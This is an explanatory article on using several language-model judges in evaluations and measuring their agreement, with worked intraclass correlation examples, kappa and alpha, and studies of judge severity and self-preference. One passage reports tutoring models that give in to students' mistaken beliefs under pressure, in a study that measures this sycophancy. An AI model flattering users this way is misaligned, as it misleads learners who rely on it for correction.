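# Using two or more model judges together: measuring their agreement and deciding whether a second judge helps

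## What is a model judge, and why use two?

A model judge is a language model prompted to score or compare the outputs of language models, usually against a written rubric. Researchers and companies use model judges for work that can't be graded with a simple answer key, such as essays, medical advice, tutoring replies or conversations with a software assistant. Human graders can do the same work, but they are slow, and too expensive for evaluations with tens of thousands of answers. The practice spread after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) compared strong models' verdicts with those of 58 experts and thousands of crowd users. The models agreed with the humans more than 80% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with each other.

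Many evaluations now use more than one judge. In a dual-judge design, two model judges independently grade the same items. An item is one output, such as an answer, an essay or a turn in a conversation. A panel has three or more judges. The extra judge is meant to make the score more trustworthy. Whether it does depends on what is wrong with a single judge's score and on what the second judge is used for.

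### From rubric to grade

Inspect is the UK AI Security Institute's program for running evaluations, and its documentation page, UK AISI's *Model Grading*, explains how it uses a model judge. The program inserts the question, the answer and a grading criterion into a template and sends the text to the judge. For a geography question, the criterion might be "The answer should name Paris as the capital of France." By default, the judge writes out its reasoning and ends with "GRADE: C" for a correct answer or "GRADE: I" for an incorrect one. The program then finds the last such line and records the letter.

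Rubrics for a graded scale are hardly longer. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) includes a prompt in which the judge must rate a response from 0 to 100, considering helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, and return only a single integer. Other prompts also require reasons. *Evaluating AI Agents* (kaiqi, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, gives an example in which a user asked an assistant for the current weather in Rome. The judge returned a score of 5 out of 5, the verdict "pass" against a threshold of 3, and a short note that the assistant had called the right weather function and reported the result clearly.

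The 0-to-100 prompt does not describe an answer worth 70 or how it differs from one worth 80, so each judge model applies its own standard.

### Scoring one answer or comparing two

With both of those rubrics, the judge scores one answer at a time, which researchers call pointwise scoring. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one, or can sometimes call a tie.

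Judges' results depend a good deal on whether they score responses separately or compare them side by side. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tests whether judges can tell when an assistant makes appropriate use of what it knows about a user. Five judges graded 403 pairs, each containing a right response and a matching one with a known error. When the judges scored each response separately from 1 to 5, the right one scored higher in 63.0% of pairs and tied in 35.9%, because the scale was too coarse to separate many of the pairs. When they saw both responses side by side, they picked the right one 89.0% of the time. Comparison identified the right response more often, but the figures imply that it also favored the wrong one more often, in 11% of pairs against only about 1% with separate scoring.

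A judge that must choose between two answers can name a winner even when it scores them almost equally. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two older OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of answers chosen to be close in quality. When the judges scored each answer separately on a ten-point scale, the average gap within a pair was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, yet both named winners when asked to choose. The order of the answers also affects the choice. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that a system shown first won 8.6 percentage points more often than the same system shown second. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders.

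Anand also found that judges agree far more about which system is better when they compare answers than when they score them. A strict judge and a lenient one can both report that answer B beats answer A even if they disagree about what a 4 means. People still use pointwise scoring because it needs only one call per answer, while comparing all the answers with each other needs one call per pair. It also indicates how good each answer is, as well as how the answers rank, but it requires the judges to use the same scale in the same way.

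### What goes wrong with one judge

The most obvious weakness of a single judge is random variation. The judge can give the same answer different grades, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove chance from a model's choice of words. In kaiqi's test, GPT-4.1 graded the same input 100 times and gave it a 3 in 40 runs and a 4 in the other 60. Running the same judge several times and averaging the grades deals with this, so random variation is a weak reason to add a second model.

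Severity is a judge's systematic tendency to give lower or higher scores than other judges to the same items, and running the same judge again does not remove it. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, ran twelve judges on Brazilian school essays marked from 0 to 1,000 and found a gap of 219 points between the most and least severe. All twelve correlated about equally well with human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56, so the correlations alone would not have revealed the gap. Adding a second judge reveals a difference in severity, but not which of the two has the right standard.

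The third worry is that judges favour outputs from their own model family. This is hard to measure, because a model that writes the best answers should rank them highly. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight current models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then rank all the answers with the names hidden. To separate bias from quality, they compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave the same answer. Every judge favoured itself, by between 0.32 and 2.94 places out of eight, with an average of 1.22. The average gain for answers from the two models in a judge's family, including the judge itself, was similar at 1.27 places. Revealing the names slightly weakened the effect, so the judges were probably responding to style or habits of reasoning rather than to the names.

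In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured family preference separately from self-preference by using judges that never graded their own text. The judges came from four older open-weight model families. Each family still received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge from that family than from the other judges. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the rest is more obvious but would have been misleading, because that statistic correlated at 0.95 with the quality of the families' answers.

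More data will not wash this kind of preference out. Let σ²ₛ be the variance between the systems under test and σ²ₛⱼ the variance that arises because particular judges favour particular systems. Anand shows that with one judge, however many items it grades, the reliability of the comparison between systems cannot exceed

σ²ₛ / (σ²ₛ + σ²ₛⱼ).

Adding items reduces other sources of error but not σ²ₛⱼ, which is divided by the number of judges. This is the best statistical argument for a second judge, but it assumes that the judges have different favourites, because two judges with the same favourite will repeat the error.

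### Three jobs for a second judge

Evaluations that report "two judges" may use the second to check the first, flag items for human review, or contribute to a combined score.

A second judge can be used to check whether a result would hold under a different judge. *From Atomic to Agentic* (2026), a benchmark of mathematical abilities, used DeepSeek-V3 as its judge and had GPT-5-mini regrade a sample that people had already labelled. The two judges agreed at a rate of 0.96 and had almost the same accuracy against the human labels, 0.85 and 0.86. *L2-Bench* (2026), which tests models as language teachers, had a more specific reason to check, because its main judge belonged to the same family as the top-ranked model. A judge from another family reproduced the verdicts on individual criteria fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.764. Kappa corrects agreement for chance and equals (pₒ − pₑ)/(1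 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. But when the verdicts were combined into scores for 11 teaching competencies, the two judges' rankings of the competencies correlated at only 0.196. *L2-Bench* treats the kappa as more informative, and 11 points are too few for a precise correlation. Still, a check has to examine the conclusions readers will draw, and readers who want to know where a model teaches badly need the competency scores.

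Using disagreement between judges to flag likely mistakes requires people to check a sample of the agreed items as well as the disputed ones. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade 4,529 tutoring replies for sycophancy, meaning that the tutor gave in to a student's mistaken belief under pressure. The judges disagreed on 530 replies, and the researchers read all of these and labelled 520 as sycophantic. They also checked 98 replies on which the judges had agreed, and overturned 10 of the verdicts. If that rate held for the roughly 4,000 agreed cases, about 400 failures would have been missed, nearly as many as disagreement caught, though a sample of 98 gives only a rough estimate. Much of the disagreement arose because Claude was stricter. It flagged 634 replies, while GPT-5.2 flagged 120, none of them from its own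 model.

A combined score should come closer to trusted human judgments than the best single judge available, or come equally close for less money.

### The 2024 jury paper

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) did much to popularize combining judges. At the time, most evaluations relied on one large model, typically GPT-4. The team, at the AI company Cohere, instead used three smaller models from different companies: Cohere's own Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each judge graded independently. For factual questions, the judges compared each answer with a reference and returned "True" or "False", and the team took the majority verdict. For open-ended chat prompts, the judges gave scores on a five-point scale, and the team averaged them.

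The tests covered six datasets. On three sets of factual questions, Cohen's kappa with human graders came out as follows.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

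On the chat prompts, the panel's ranking of models correlated at 0.917 with the ranking from public votes, compared with 0.817 for GPT-4's ranking. Running all three small models cost seven to eight times less than running GPT-4.

In the main comparison, the panel beat GPT-4 throughout the table. It beat its own best member by only 0.014 on Natural Questions and 0.004 on TriviaQA, and on HotpotQA Haiku alone did better than the panel. Each set had only a few hundred items, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, later found that a panel of nine did not meaningfully beat its best member either.

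GPT-4 also had a poor prompt. When Verga and colleagues told the judges not to overthink the task, GPT-4's kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725, while the panel's fell from 0.763 to 0.699 because of GPT-3.5. When each used its better prompt, the panel still led, but by 0.038 instead of 0.136. The best-supported finding is that, for this kind of matching task, three cheap models could replace an expensive one.

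### Two teachers and a pile of essays

The vocabulary for describing judges comes largely from educational testing. Suppose, for example, that two teachers mark the same essays out of 100.

Reliability is how closely the marks would match if the teacher marked the pile of essays again next week, or if a colleague marked it instead. Validity is whether the marks measure what they should, in this case the quality of the writing. A teacher who marks by length alone will be very reliable but not valid. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found a similar problem in model judges. Of the 16 judges they tested for both properties, two repeated their own verdicts almost perfectly, with a reliability above 0.95, but strongly favoured answers according to the position they appeared in.

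Severity is a teacher's habit of marking everyone down or up. Scale use is broader and covers which part of the scale a teacher uses and how widely the marks spread. One teacher may give marks from 40 to 95, while another keeps everyone between 65 and 80. Rank agreement is only about whether the two teachers put the essays in the same order. Researchers usually measure it with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical.

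Two judges can rank items the same way but give them different scores. When *Omni-Persona* (2026), a benchmark of personalised assistants, replaced its judge GPT-5.4-mini with GPT-5.6 Sol, the models' absolute scores moved more than their ranking on its main measure of accuracy. In a simpler example, one teacher might give five good essays 80, 81, 82, 83 and 84, while another gives them 70, 71, 72, 73 and 74, in the same order. Spearman's correlation between their marks is exactly 1. The intraclass correlation coefficient measures how much of the variation in marks reflects the essays rather than the teachers. Its absolute-agreement form counts a difference between the teachers' averages as disagreement, so it is about 0.05 for these marks, compared with 1 if the marks had matched.

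## How does an intraclass correlation measure agreement between judges?

The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, estimates the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items. It has several forms because researchers can count different things as error. In an example from *Intraclass Correlations* (Shrout and Fleiss, 1979), four judges rated six items, and the paper's six forms of the ICC gave values from 0.17 to 0.91 for the same 24 ratings.

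### Splitting up the variation

The calculation starts from a table with a row for each item and a column for each judge. Suppose judges A and B grade the same five answers, each out of ten.

| Answer | Judge A | Judge B | Mean | Residual for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 5.0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 5.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 6 | 9 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 8 | 10 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
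| Mean | 4.8 | 8.8 | 6.8 | |

The scores vary between items, with answer means from 5 to 9, and between judges, with B averaging four points higher than A. The residual is the variation that remains. Answer 1 has a mean of 5, and A scores two points below the two judges' mean on average, so A's expected score for it is 3. A's actual score is 2, which leaves a residual of −1. With two judges, B's residuals are the same as A's with the signs reversed.

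Analysis of variance summarizes each part as a mean square, which is a sum of squared deviations divided by its degrees of freedom (the number of deviations that can vary independently). Let n be the number of items, k the number of judges and xᵢⱼ judge j's score for item i. Let rᵢ be the mean of row i, cⱼ the mean of column j and m the mean of all the scores. Then:

- MSR, for rows (items) = k × Σ(rᵢ − m)² / (n − 1)
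- MSC, for columns (judges) = n × Σ(cⱼ − m)² / (k − 1)
- MSE, for the residual = Σ(xᵢⱼ − rᵢ − cⱼ + m)² / ((n − 1)(k − 1))
- MSW, within items = Σ(xᵢⱼ − rᵢ)² / (n(k − 1))

For the five answers, the row means differ from 6.8 by −1.8, −1.3, 0.2, 0.7 and 2.2. The squares of these differences add up to 10.3. Multiplying by 2, the number of judges, gives 20.6, and dividing by the four degrees of freedom gives an MSR of 5.15. The other mean squares are calculated in a similar way.

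| Source of variation | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 20.6 | 4 | MSR = 5.15 |
| Judges | 40.0 | 1 | MSC = 40.00 |
| Residual | 5.0 | 4 | MSE = 1.25 |
| Within items (judges plus residual) | 45.0 | 5 | MSW = 9.00 |

The residual combines random noise with a judge's particular reaction to a particular answer, such as a dislike of its bullet points. Shrout and Fleiss point out that nobody can separate the two when each judge grades each item only once. Asking people to grade everything again is expensive, but a model judge can regrade the whole set cheaply, so there is little reason to leave the two mixed together when the judges are models.

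### From mean squares to coefficients

MSR is not yet the variance between items, because noise also makes the row means vary. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, derive what each mean square estimates. Write σ²ᵢ for the variance between items, σ²ⱼ for the variance between judges and σ²ₑ for the residual variance. On average, MSR equals kσ²ᵢ + σ²ₑ, MSC equals nσ²ⱼ + σ²ₑ, and MSE equals σ²ₑ alone. Subtracting MSE from the other two therefore isolates the variances. In the example they are:

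- σ²ᵢ = (5.15 − 1.25) / 2 = 1.95
- σ²ⱼ = (40 − 1.25) / 5 = 7.75
- σ²ₑ = 1.25

The consistency ICC, ICC(C,1), leaves the judges' variance out of the denominator. The absolute-agreement ICC, ICC(A,1), keeps it in.

ICC(C,1) = σ²ᵢ / (σ²ᵢ + σ²ₑ) = 1.95 / 3.20 = 0.61

ICC(A,1) = σ²ᵢ / (σ²ᵢ + σ²ⱼ + σ²ₑ) = 1.95 / 10.95 = 0.18

Papers and software usually write the same formulas in mean squares:

ICC(C,1) = (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (k − 1)MSE) = 3.9 / 6.4 = 0.61

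ICC(A,1) = (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (k − 1)MSE + (k/n)(MSC − MSE)) = 3.9 / 21.9 = 0.18

The one-way form, ICC(1), has no record of which judge gave which score. It can't separate judges from residual, so it treats everything within an item as noise:

ICC(1) = (MSR − MSW) / (MSR + (k − 1)MSW) = −3.85 / 14.15 = −0.27

The same ten scores therefore yield 0.61, 0.18 or −0.27, mostly because B is so much more lenient than A.

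Each form also has an average-measures version, which estimates the reliability of the mean of k judges' scores:

ICC(k) = (MSR − MSW) / MSR = −0.75

ICC(C,k) = (MSR − MSE) / MSR = 0.76

ICC(A,k) = (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (MSC − MSE)/n) = 0.30

### Two sets of names

Shrout and Fleiss numbered their forms of the intraclass correlation. McGraw and Wong (1996), in *Forming Inferences About Some Intraclass Correlation Coefficients*, replaced the numbers with letters, A for agreement and C for consistency. Papers on model judges use both systems.

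| Form | Shrout and Fleiss | McGraw and Wong | Five answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way, one judge | ICC(1,1) | ICC(1) | −0.27 |
| Absolute agreement, one judge | ICC(2,1) | ICC(A,1) | 0.18 |
| Consistency, one judge | ICC(3,1) | ICC(C,1) | 0.61 |
| One-way, mean of k judges | ICC(1,k) | ICC(k) | −0.75 |
| Absolute agreement, mean of k judges | ICC(2,k) | ICC(A,k) | 0.30 |
| Consistency, mean of k judges | ICC(3,k) | ICC(C,k) | 0.76 |

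Shrout and Fleiss's older numbering ties two separate choices together. It pairs absolute agreement with "random" judges, meaning a sample from a larger group, and consistency with "fixed" judges, meaning the only ones of interest. McGraw and Wong allowed all four combinations. In a standard guide, *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, Koo and Li (2016) list the ten resulting forms and note that random and fixed judges lead to the same calculation, but with fixed judges the coefficient describes only the judges in the study. The guide's formula for ICC(1,1) mistakenly has k + 1 in the denominator instead of k − 1, which Shrout and Fleiss give correctly.

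ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark (2022), in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, argue that researchers should seldom, if ever, treat raters as fixed. Model judges are a better candidate for an exception than most human raters, since a team can run exactly the same model on every item for as long as that version is available. But someone reading the results usually wants to know whether another reasonable judge would have given similar scores, and for that the judges have to stand for a larger group.

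### Which form fits which use

Absolute agreement is the right standard when a decision depends on the actual score. If a company sets a pass mark of 7, judge A passes one of the five answers and judge B passes all of them. The ICC(A,1) of 0.18 is a good indication that the judges are not interchangeable for this purpose. Absolute agreement is also the right standard when comparing a score with last year's if the judge has changed.

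If the same judge grades every system in a comparison, its severity shifts all the averages by the same amount and doesn't affect the differences between them, so ICC(C,1) is a suitable measure. It is stricter than a rank correlation because the gaps between items must also be similar. Judges A and B ranked the answers in nearly the same order, but their consistency is 0.61 because A put six points between the worst and best answers and B put only two.

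ICC(1) is for evaluations in which each item gets a different set of judges, for example when a service sends each answer to whichever two models in a pool are free. An answer may then score badly because it got two strict judges, and you can't tell this from the scores alone. Differences in severity therefore count as noise, and ICC(1) estimates the same quantity as ICC(A,1) would if every judge had graded everything. The −0.27 in the example comes from applying the formula to the wrong design, since A and B both graded all five answers. Shrout and Fleiss warn that this mistake leads to underestimating reliability, and Liljequist and colleagues conclude that nobody should use ICC(1) when judges differ noticeably in severity.

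Many large evaluations fall between these designs: each judge grades only some of the items, and the judges' sets of items partly overlap. Ten Hove and colleagues say that researchers often analyze such data as if every item had different judges, or as if every judge had graded every item, and that neither is appropriate. The coefficients have to come from variances estimated for the actual pattern of overlap.

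The choice of coefficient depends as much on how the team will analyze the main study as on which judge grades which answers. Suppose a team has 10,000 answers and wants to save money by giving half to each of two judges. It first runs a pilot in which both judges grade the same 200 answers. If the team then analyzes all 10,000 scores together, the judges' difference in severity adds to the variation, and the team should use ICC(A,1) from the pilot. If the team instead compares systems separately within each judge's half and averages the two differences, the difference in severity cancels out and ICC(C,1) applies. Shrout and Fleiss make this argument for human raters and add that a researcher may have to use the separate analysis if the two coefficients are far apart.

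The statistician John Bartko rejected consistency as a kind of reliability, holding that judges are reliable only if they agree. James Algina objected that this ruled out studies in which a fixed set of judges does all the rating, and Shrout and Fleiss sided with him. If one judge, or the average of one set of judges, supplies every score, a constant shift doesn't affect how those scores correlate with other measures, so ICC(A,1) would understate their usefulness. This argument holds for correlations and rankings, but not for a pass mark, where a constant shift can change which items pass.

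For most dual-judge designs, the simplest course is to compute all three single-score coefficients before choosing a model, as Liljequist and colleagues recommend. If the coefficients are nearly equal, differences in severity between the judges are not a problem. If ICC(C,1) is clearly higher than ICC(A,1), they are, and the researcher should report both coefficients. The ratio MSC/MSE can be used to test for a difference in severity. In the example it is 32, and with one and four degrees of freedom, a ratio that large would occur by chance about once in 200 times if the judges were equally severe. With thousands of items, the test will also detect differences too small to matter, so the researcher should report the judges' average scores alongside the result.

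### One judge's score or the average

*VideoFDB* (Mazumdar, Park and colleagues, 2026) clearly shows the gap between single and average measures. It is a benchmark that tests whether assistants in spoken video conversations respond well to cues such as a laugh, a nod or a pause for thought. The judges read a transcript with timings and a written description of what happened, without watching the video, then score the reply from 0 to 5. To check the rubrics, the team had Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same clips.

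| Rubric | Clips | ICC(A,1), with 95% interval | ICC(A,k), with 95% interval | Pairs of scores within one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 220 | 0.63 (0.55–0.70) | 0.84 (0.79–0.87) | 77.7% |
| Conversational flow | 112 | 0.76 (0.67–0.83) | 0.90 (0.86–0.93) | 88.7% |
| Visual grounding | 124 | 0.50 (0.39–0.60) | 0.75 (0.66–0.82) | 80.6% |

The higher figures do not come from better judges or better agreement. They follow from the lower ones through the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of an average of k scores:

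ICC(A,k) = k × ICC(A,1) / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC(A,1))

For visual grounding (whether the reply fits what the user did on screen), this is 3 × 0.50 / (1 + 2 × 0.50) = 0.75. Averaging helps because the judges' individual errors partly cancel out. The formula assumes that they cancel, but a mistake the judges share will remain in the average.

Which ICC to quote depends on which score the evaluation uses. According to the main text of *VideoFDB*, GPT-4o does the scoring, so the single-judge values of 0.63, 0.76 and 0.50 apply. But an appendix describes the leaderboard scores as the mean of three judges, and the averaged values would apply to those. A reader who sees only "ICC = 0.75" for visual grounding might think that any one of these judges scores it fairly reliably, but the estimate for one judge is 0.50.

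The gap between the reliability of a single judge and that of the average grows with the number of judges. Shrout and Fleiss describe a 1972 study in which 30 observers rated the warmth of 15 people. The researcher correctly reported a reliability of 0.90 for the observers' average, but then drew conclusions about individual observers, whose reliability was below 0.30. With enough judges, the average can be reliable even when each judge is very unreliable. Shrout and Fleiss advise reporting both values whenever the evaluation uses an average but readers will want to generalize to single judges.

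The Spearman–Brown formula also works in reverse. To reach a target reliability T when one judge has reliability R, the number of judges needed is

m = T(1 − R) / (R(1 − T)),

rounded up. For visual grounding and a target of 0.75, an R of 0.50 gives three judges. Shrout and Fleiss recommend using the lower end of the confidence interval for R to be safe. That end is 0.39, and it gives five. Either answer assumes that the additional judges will resemble the first three and will make independent errors.

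### Other agreement statistics

Researchers also report agreement between judges with several other statistics. For the five answers, they come out as follows.

| Statistic | Value |
|---|---|
| Pearson's correlation | 0.98 |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.95 |
| ICC(C,1) | 0.61 |
| ICC(A,1) | 0.18 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.15 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, for numerical scores | −0.23 |
| ICC(1) | −0.27 |

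When one judge's scores are plotted against the other's, Pearson's correlation is high if the points lie near any rising straight line. It therefore ignores differences between the judges in average and spread, while ICC(C,1) ignores only the difference in average. ICC(A,1) is high only when the points lie near the line on which the two scores are equal. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, chose ICC(A,1) over Pearson's correlation because they wanted to know whether models and people gave the same scores.

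Spearman's correlation is Pearson's correlation applied to ranks. It is slightly below 1 here because B gave two pairs of answers the same score. It is the natural choice when an evaluation uses only the ranking, or when there is no reason to treat the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 8 to 9, as the ICC does.

Quadratic weighted kappa extends Cohen's kappa to ordered grades. Ordinary kappa counts a 5 against a 6 as a complete disagreement, just like a 2 against an 8. The weighted version penalizes each disagreement by the square of the gap:

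weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

The gaps between A and B are 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2, and their squares average 18. If each of A's scores were paired at random with one of B's, the average squared gap would be 21.12, so quadratic weighted kappa is 1 − 18/21.12 = 0.15. This is close to the ICC(A,1) of 0.18, and the two statistics become practically the same when two judges score many items. Quadratic weighted kappa therefore measures absolute agreement, and a difference in severity between the judges lowers it.

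Krippendorff's alpha has the same structure, but it gets its chance level by pooling the scores of all the judges. For the five answers, the expected squared gap is then 14.58, and alpha is 1 − 18/14.58 = −0.23. Pooling ignores which judge gave which score, so alpha behaves much like ICC(1). Alpha is convenient for messy data because it can handle missing grades and any number of judges, but it is a poor choice for showing that two judges with different standards agree on the order of the answers.

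These differences can change which judge looks best. Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025) compared six older models with human ratings in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, using a scale from 1 to 4 for an AI legal research tool at Bloomberg. Llama 2 70B came second by Spearman's correlation, at 0.68, but fifth by Krippendorff's alpha, at 0.32, and it matched the human rating exactly only 26% of the time. It was evidently much better at ranking items than at choosing the right score. A team could have used it to rank search results, but would have needed to correct its scale before reporting an average relevance score.

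Pradhan and colleagues also argue that alpha is misleading when most items get the same grade, as often happens when judges check for rare faults like invented facts. Expected chance agreement is then so high that even judges who nearly always match can get a low alpha. They prefer Gwet's AC2, whose chance correction is less sensitive to lopsided grades. For GPT-4o, the quadratic version of AC2 was 0.78, compared with 0.70 for alpha and 0.35 for unweighted kappa. AC2 is a reasonable measure of how often judges will give similar grades, but it is less informative about whether they can tell a good answer from a bad one. A low alpha on lopsided data may be a sign that the study has too few bad answers to test that ability.

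### How uncertain the coefficient is

The example has only five answers, so all its ICC estimates are imprecise. Shrout and Fleiss give an exact confidence interval for ICC(C,1), assuming normally distributed effects. It uses the ratio F = MSR/MSE, which is 4.12 here, and the 97.5th percentile of the F distribution with four and four degrees of freedom, which is 9.60. Dividing 4.12 by 9.60 gives 0.43, and multiplying them gives 39.6. Substituting each result for F in (F − 1)/(F + k − 1) gives 95% limits of −0.40 and 0.95, so the data are compatible with almost any level of consistency.

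If the coefficient stayed at 0.61 with two judges, 30 items would narrow the interval to between 0.32 and 0.79, and 100 items to between 0.47 and 0.72. A check with two judges on a few dozen items can therefore detect very poor consistency but can't distinguish mediocre consistency from good.

ICC(A,1) is harder to estimate precisely. Shrout and Fleiss's approximate method gives an interval from about −0.07 to 0.75 for the example, and adding items narrows it only up to a point. Two judges provide only one difference in severity, which is very little evidence of how much judges in general differ. Grading 10,000 answers would measure the gap between A and B precisely, but it would add almost nothing about the gap to expect between two other judges. Estimating that gap better requires more judges, which is a reason to try several in a pilot even if the main evaluation will use one or two.

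### Poor, moderate, good, excellent

Koo and Li suggest calling an ICC below 0.50 poor, 0.50 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.90 good and above 0.90 excellent. Papers on model judges often borrow these labels, as Mazumdar and colleagues do for *VideoFDB*. These cutoffs are conventions, and the psychologist Domenic Cicchetti's 1994 scale, also widely quoted, calls 0.60 to 0.74 good. A single judge's ICC of 0.63 for fluency is therefore moderate on Koo and Li's scale and good on Cicchetti's.

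Koo and Li say there are no standard values for acceptable reliability. They propose their labels for studies with at least 30 varied items and at least three judges, which excludes every dual-judge design. They also apply the labels to the confidence interval rather than the estimate. In their example, an ICC of 0.932 has an interval from 0.879 to 0.965, so they call the reliability good to excellent. By the same rule, a single judge's score for visual grounding in *VideoFDB*, with an ICC interval from 0.39 to 0.60, has poor to moderate reliability.

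Readers also can't interpret a label such as "poor" or "good" without knowing which form of the coefficient it describes. The scores for the five answers have poor absolute agreement, moderate consistency and, if the two scores for each answer are averaged, good consistency. Ten Hove and colleagues warn that researchers who want to defend a rating method could search for the coefficient that makes it look best.

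Even after the form of ICC is chosen, its value depends on how much the items differ. In *VideoFDB*, half of the clips used to check the judges contained the real human reply and half a random one. Most judges can tell these apart, which increases the variance between items. The same judges would probably get a lower ICC on replies from competing assistants, which are more alike. The separate rubrics also suggest this effect. The judges' scores were closer together for visual grounding than for fluency, with an average gap of 0.82 points compared with 0.98, but the ICC was lower. Mazumdar and colleagues attribute the low ICC to the difficulty of judging visual cues, but the smaller gaps suggest it is at least partly because the clips differed less on that rubric.

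Pooling different kinds of task can inflate the coefficient in a similar way. Li and colleagues had six models and twelve graduate students score 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. The panel of models was highly reliable across all 150 items, but the models agreed much less on the benchmarks of open-ended writing and conversation. When some tasks typically get high scores and others get low ones, any judge will reproduce those large differences, so a pooled ICC can be excellent even if the judges barely agree within the task that matters.

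The ICC needed also depends on the decision. An ICC of 0.50 is too low for rejecting individual answers, but it may be adequate for comparing two systems by their averages over hundreds of answers, because averaging reduces random errors. Mazumdar and colleagues make this argument for visual grounding, where they interpret only differences between models' averages over 105 test clips. The argument holds for random errors and a constant difference in severity, but not for a judge's preference for one system's style.

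A very low ICC needs to be interpreted as carefully as a high one. In *How Far Are We?*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared automatic scores with expert judgments of model-written reports for a Chinese mathematical modeling contest. The ICC(2,1) was 0.012 with a general rubric and 0.673 with detailed criteria for each problem and each stage of the work. They take the first figure to mean that the general rubric had virtually no alignment with the experts. But most scores under that rubric were between about 6.5 and 8.5, and bunched or overly generous scores can bring absolute agreement close to zero even when the order is partly right. Reporting ICC(C,1) and Spearman's correlation as well would have helped to show whether the general rubric led to wrong judgments of the reports or mainly to scores that covered too little of the scale.

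## Why can the coefficient be near zero or negative when two judges rank answers alike?

With two judges, the ICC formulas reduce to four quantities calculated from the raw scores: the variance of each judge's scores, the covariance between the judges and the gap between their averages. Only the covariance reflects whether the judges favour the same answers. The other three can lower a coefficient to zero, or in some forms below zero, while the order of the answers stays the same.

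### The formulas for two judges

Write s₁² and s₂² for the judges' variances, c for their covariance and d for the difference between their averages. The covariance is positive when the judges tend to score the same answers above their own averages. An answer's mean is half the sum of its two scores, and its residuals are plus and minus half the difference between them, after subtracting d. It follows that

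- MSR = (s₁² + s₂² + 2c) / 2
- MSE = (s₁² + s₂² − 2c) / 2
- MSC = nd² / 2

MSR minus MSE is 2c, and MSR plus MSE is s₁² + s₂², so the consistency form is

ICC(C,1) = 2c / (s₁² + s₂²)

The absolute-agreement form also has the gap between the judges in its denominator:

ICC(A,1) = 2c / (s₁² + s₂² + d² − (s₁² + s₂² − 2c)/n)

With many items the last term vanishes, which leaves

ICC(A,1) ≈ 2c / (s₁² + s₂² + d²)

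Statisticians also call this expression the concordance correlation coefficient. For the one-way form, MSW approaches (s₁² + s₂² − 2c + d²)/2, and

ICC(1) ≈ (2c − d²/2) / (s₁² + s₂² + d²/2)

For two judges and many items, Krippendorff's alpha for numerical scores reduces to the formula for ICC(1). In the notation of *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), alpha is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ. The observed disagreement Dₒ is s₁² + s₂² − 2c + d². The disagreement expected by chance, Dₑ, is twice the variance of the pooled scores, which equals s₁² + s₂² + d²/2.

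### A constant gap between the judges

The gap d appears in the numerator of only the one-way form, so both two-way forms take the sign of the covariance, however much the judges differ in severity. A constant gap can shrink ICC(A,1) towards zero but cannot make it negative, and it does not change ICC(C,1). ICC(1) and alpha become negative when d² exceeds 4c.

Suppose two judges' scores each have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.9. As the gap between their averages grows, the coefficients for a large set of items change as follows.

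| Gap d | ICC(C,1) | ICC(A,1) | ICC(1) and alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.16 | −0.42 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.62 |

The one-way form becomes negative once the gap exceeds about 1.9. The same thing happened with the five answers that gave an ICC(1) of −0.27.

Liljequist and colleagues show that, in general, when judges differ in severity, the numerator of ICC(1) estimates the variance between items minus 1/k times the variance between judges, where k is the number of judges. With two judges, the coefficient falls below zero once the variance between judges is more than twice the variance between items. With ten judges, the variance between judges would have to be more than ten times as large as the variance between items, so designs with two judges are the most prone to this problem.

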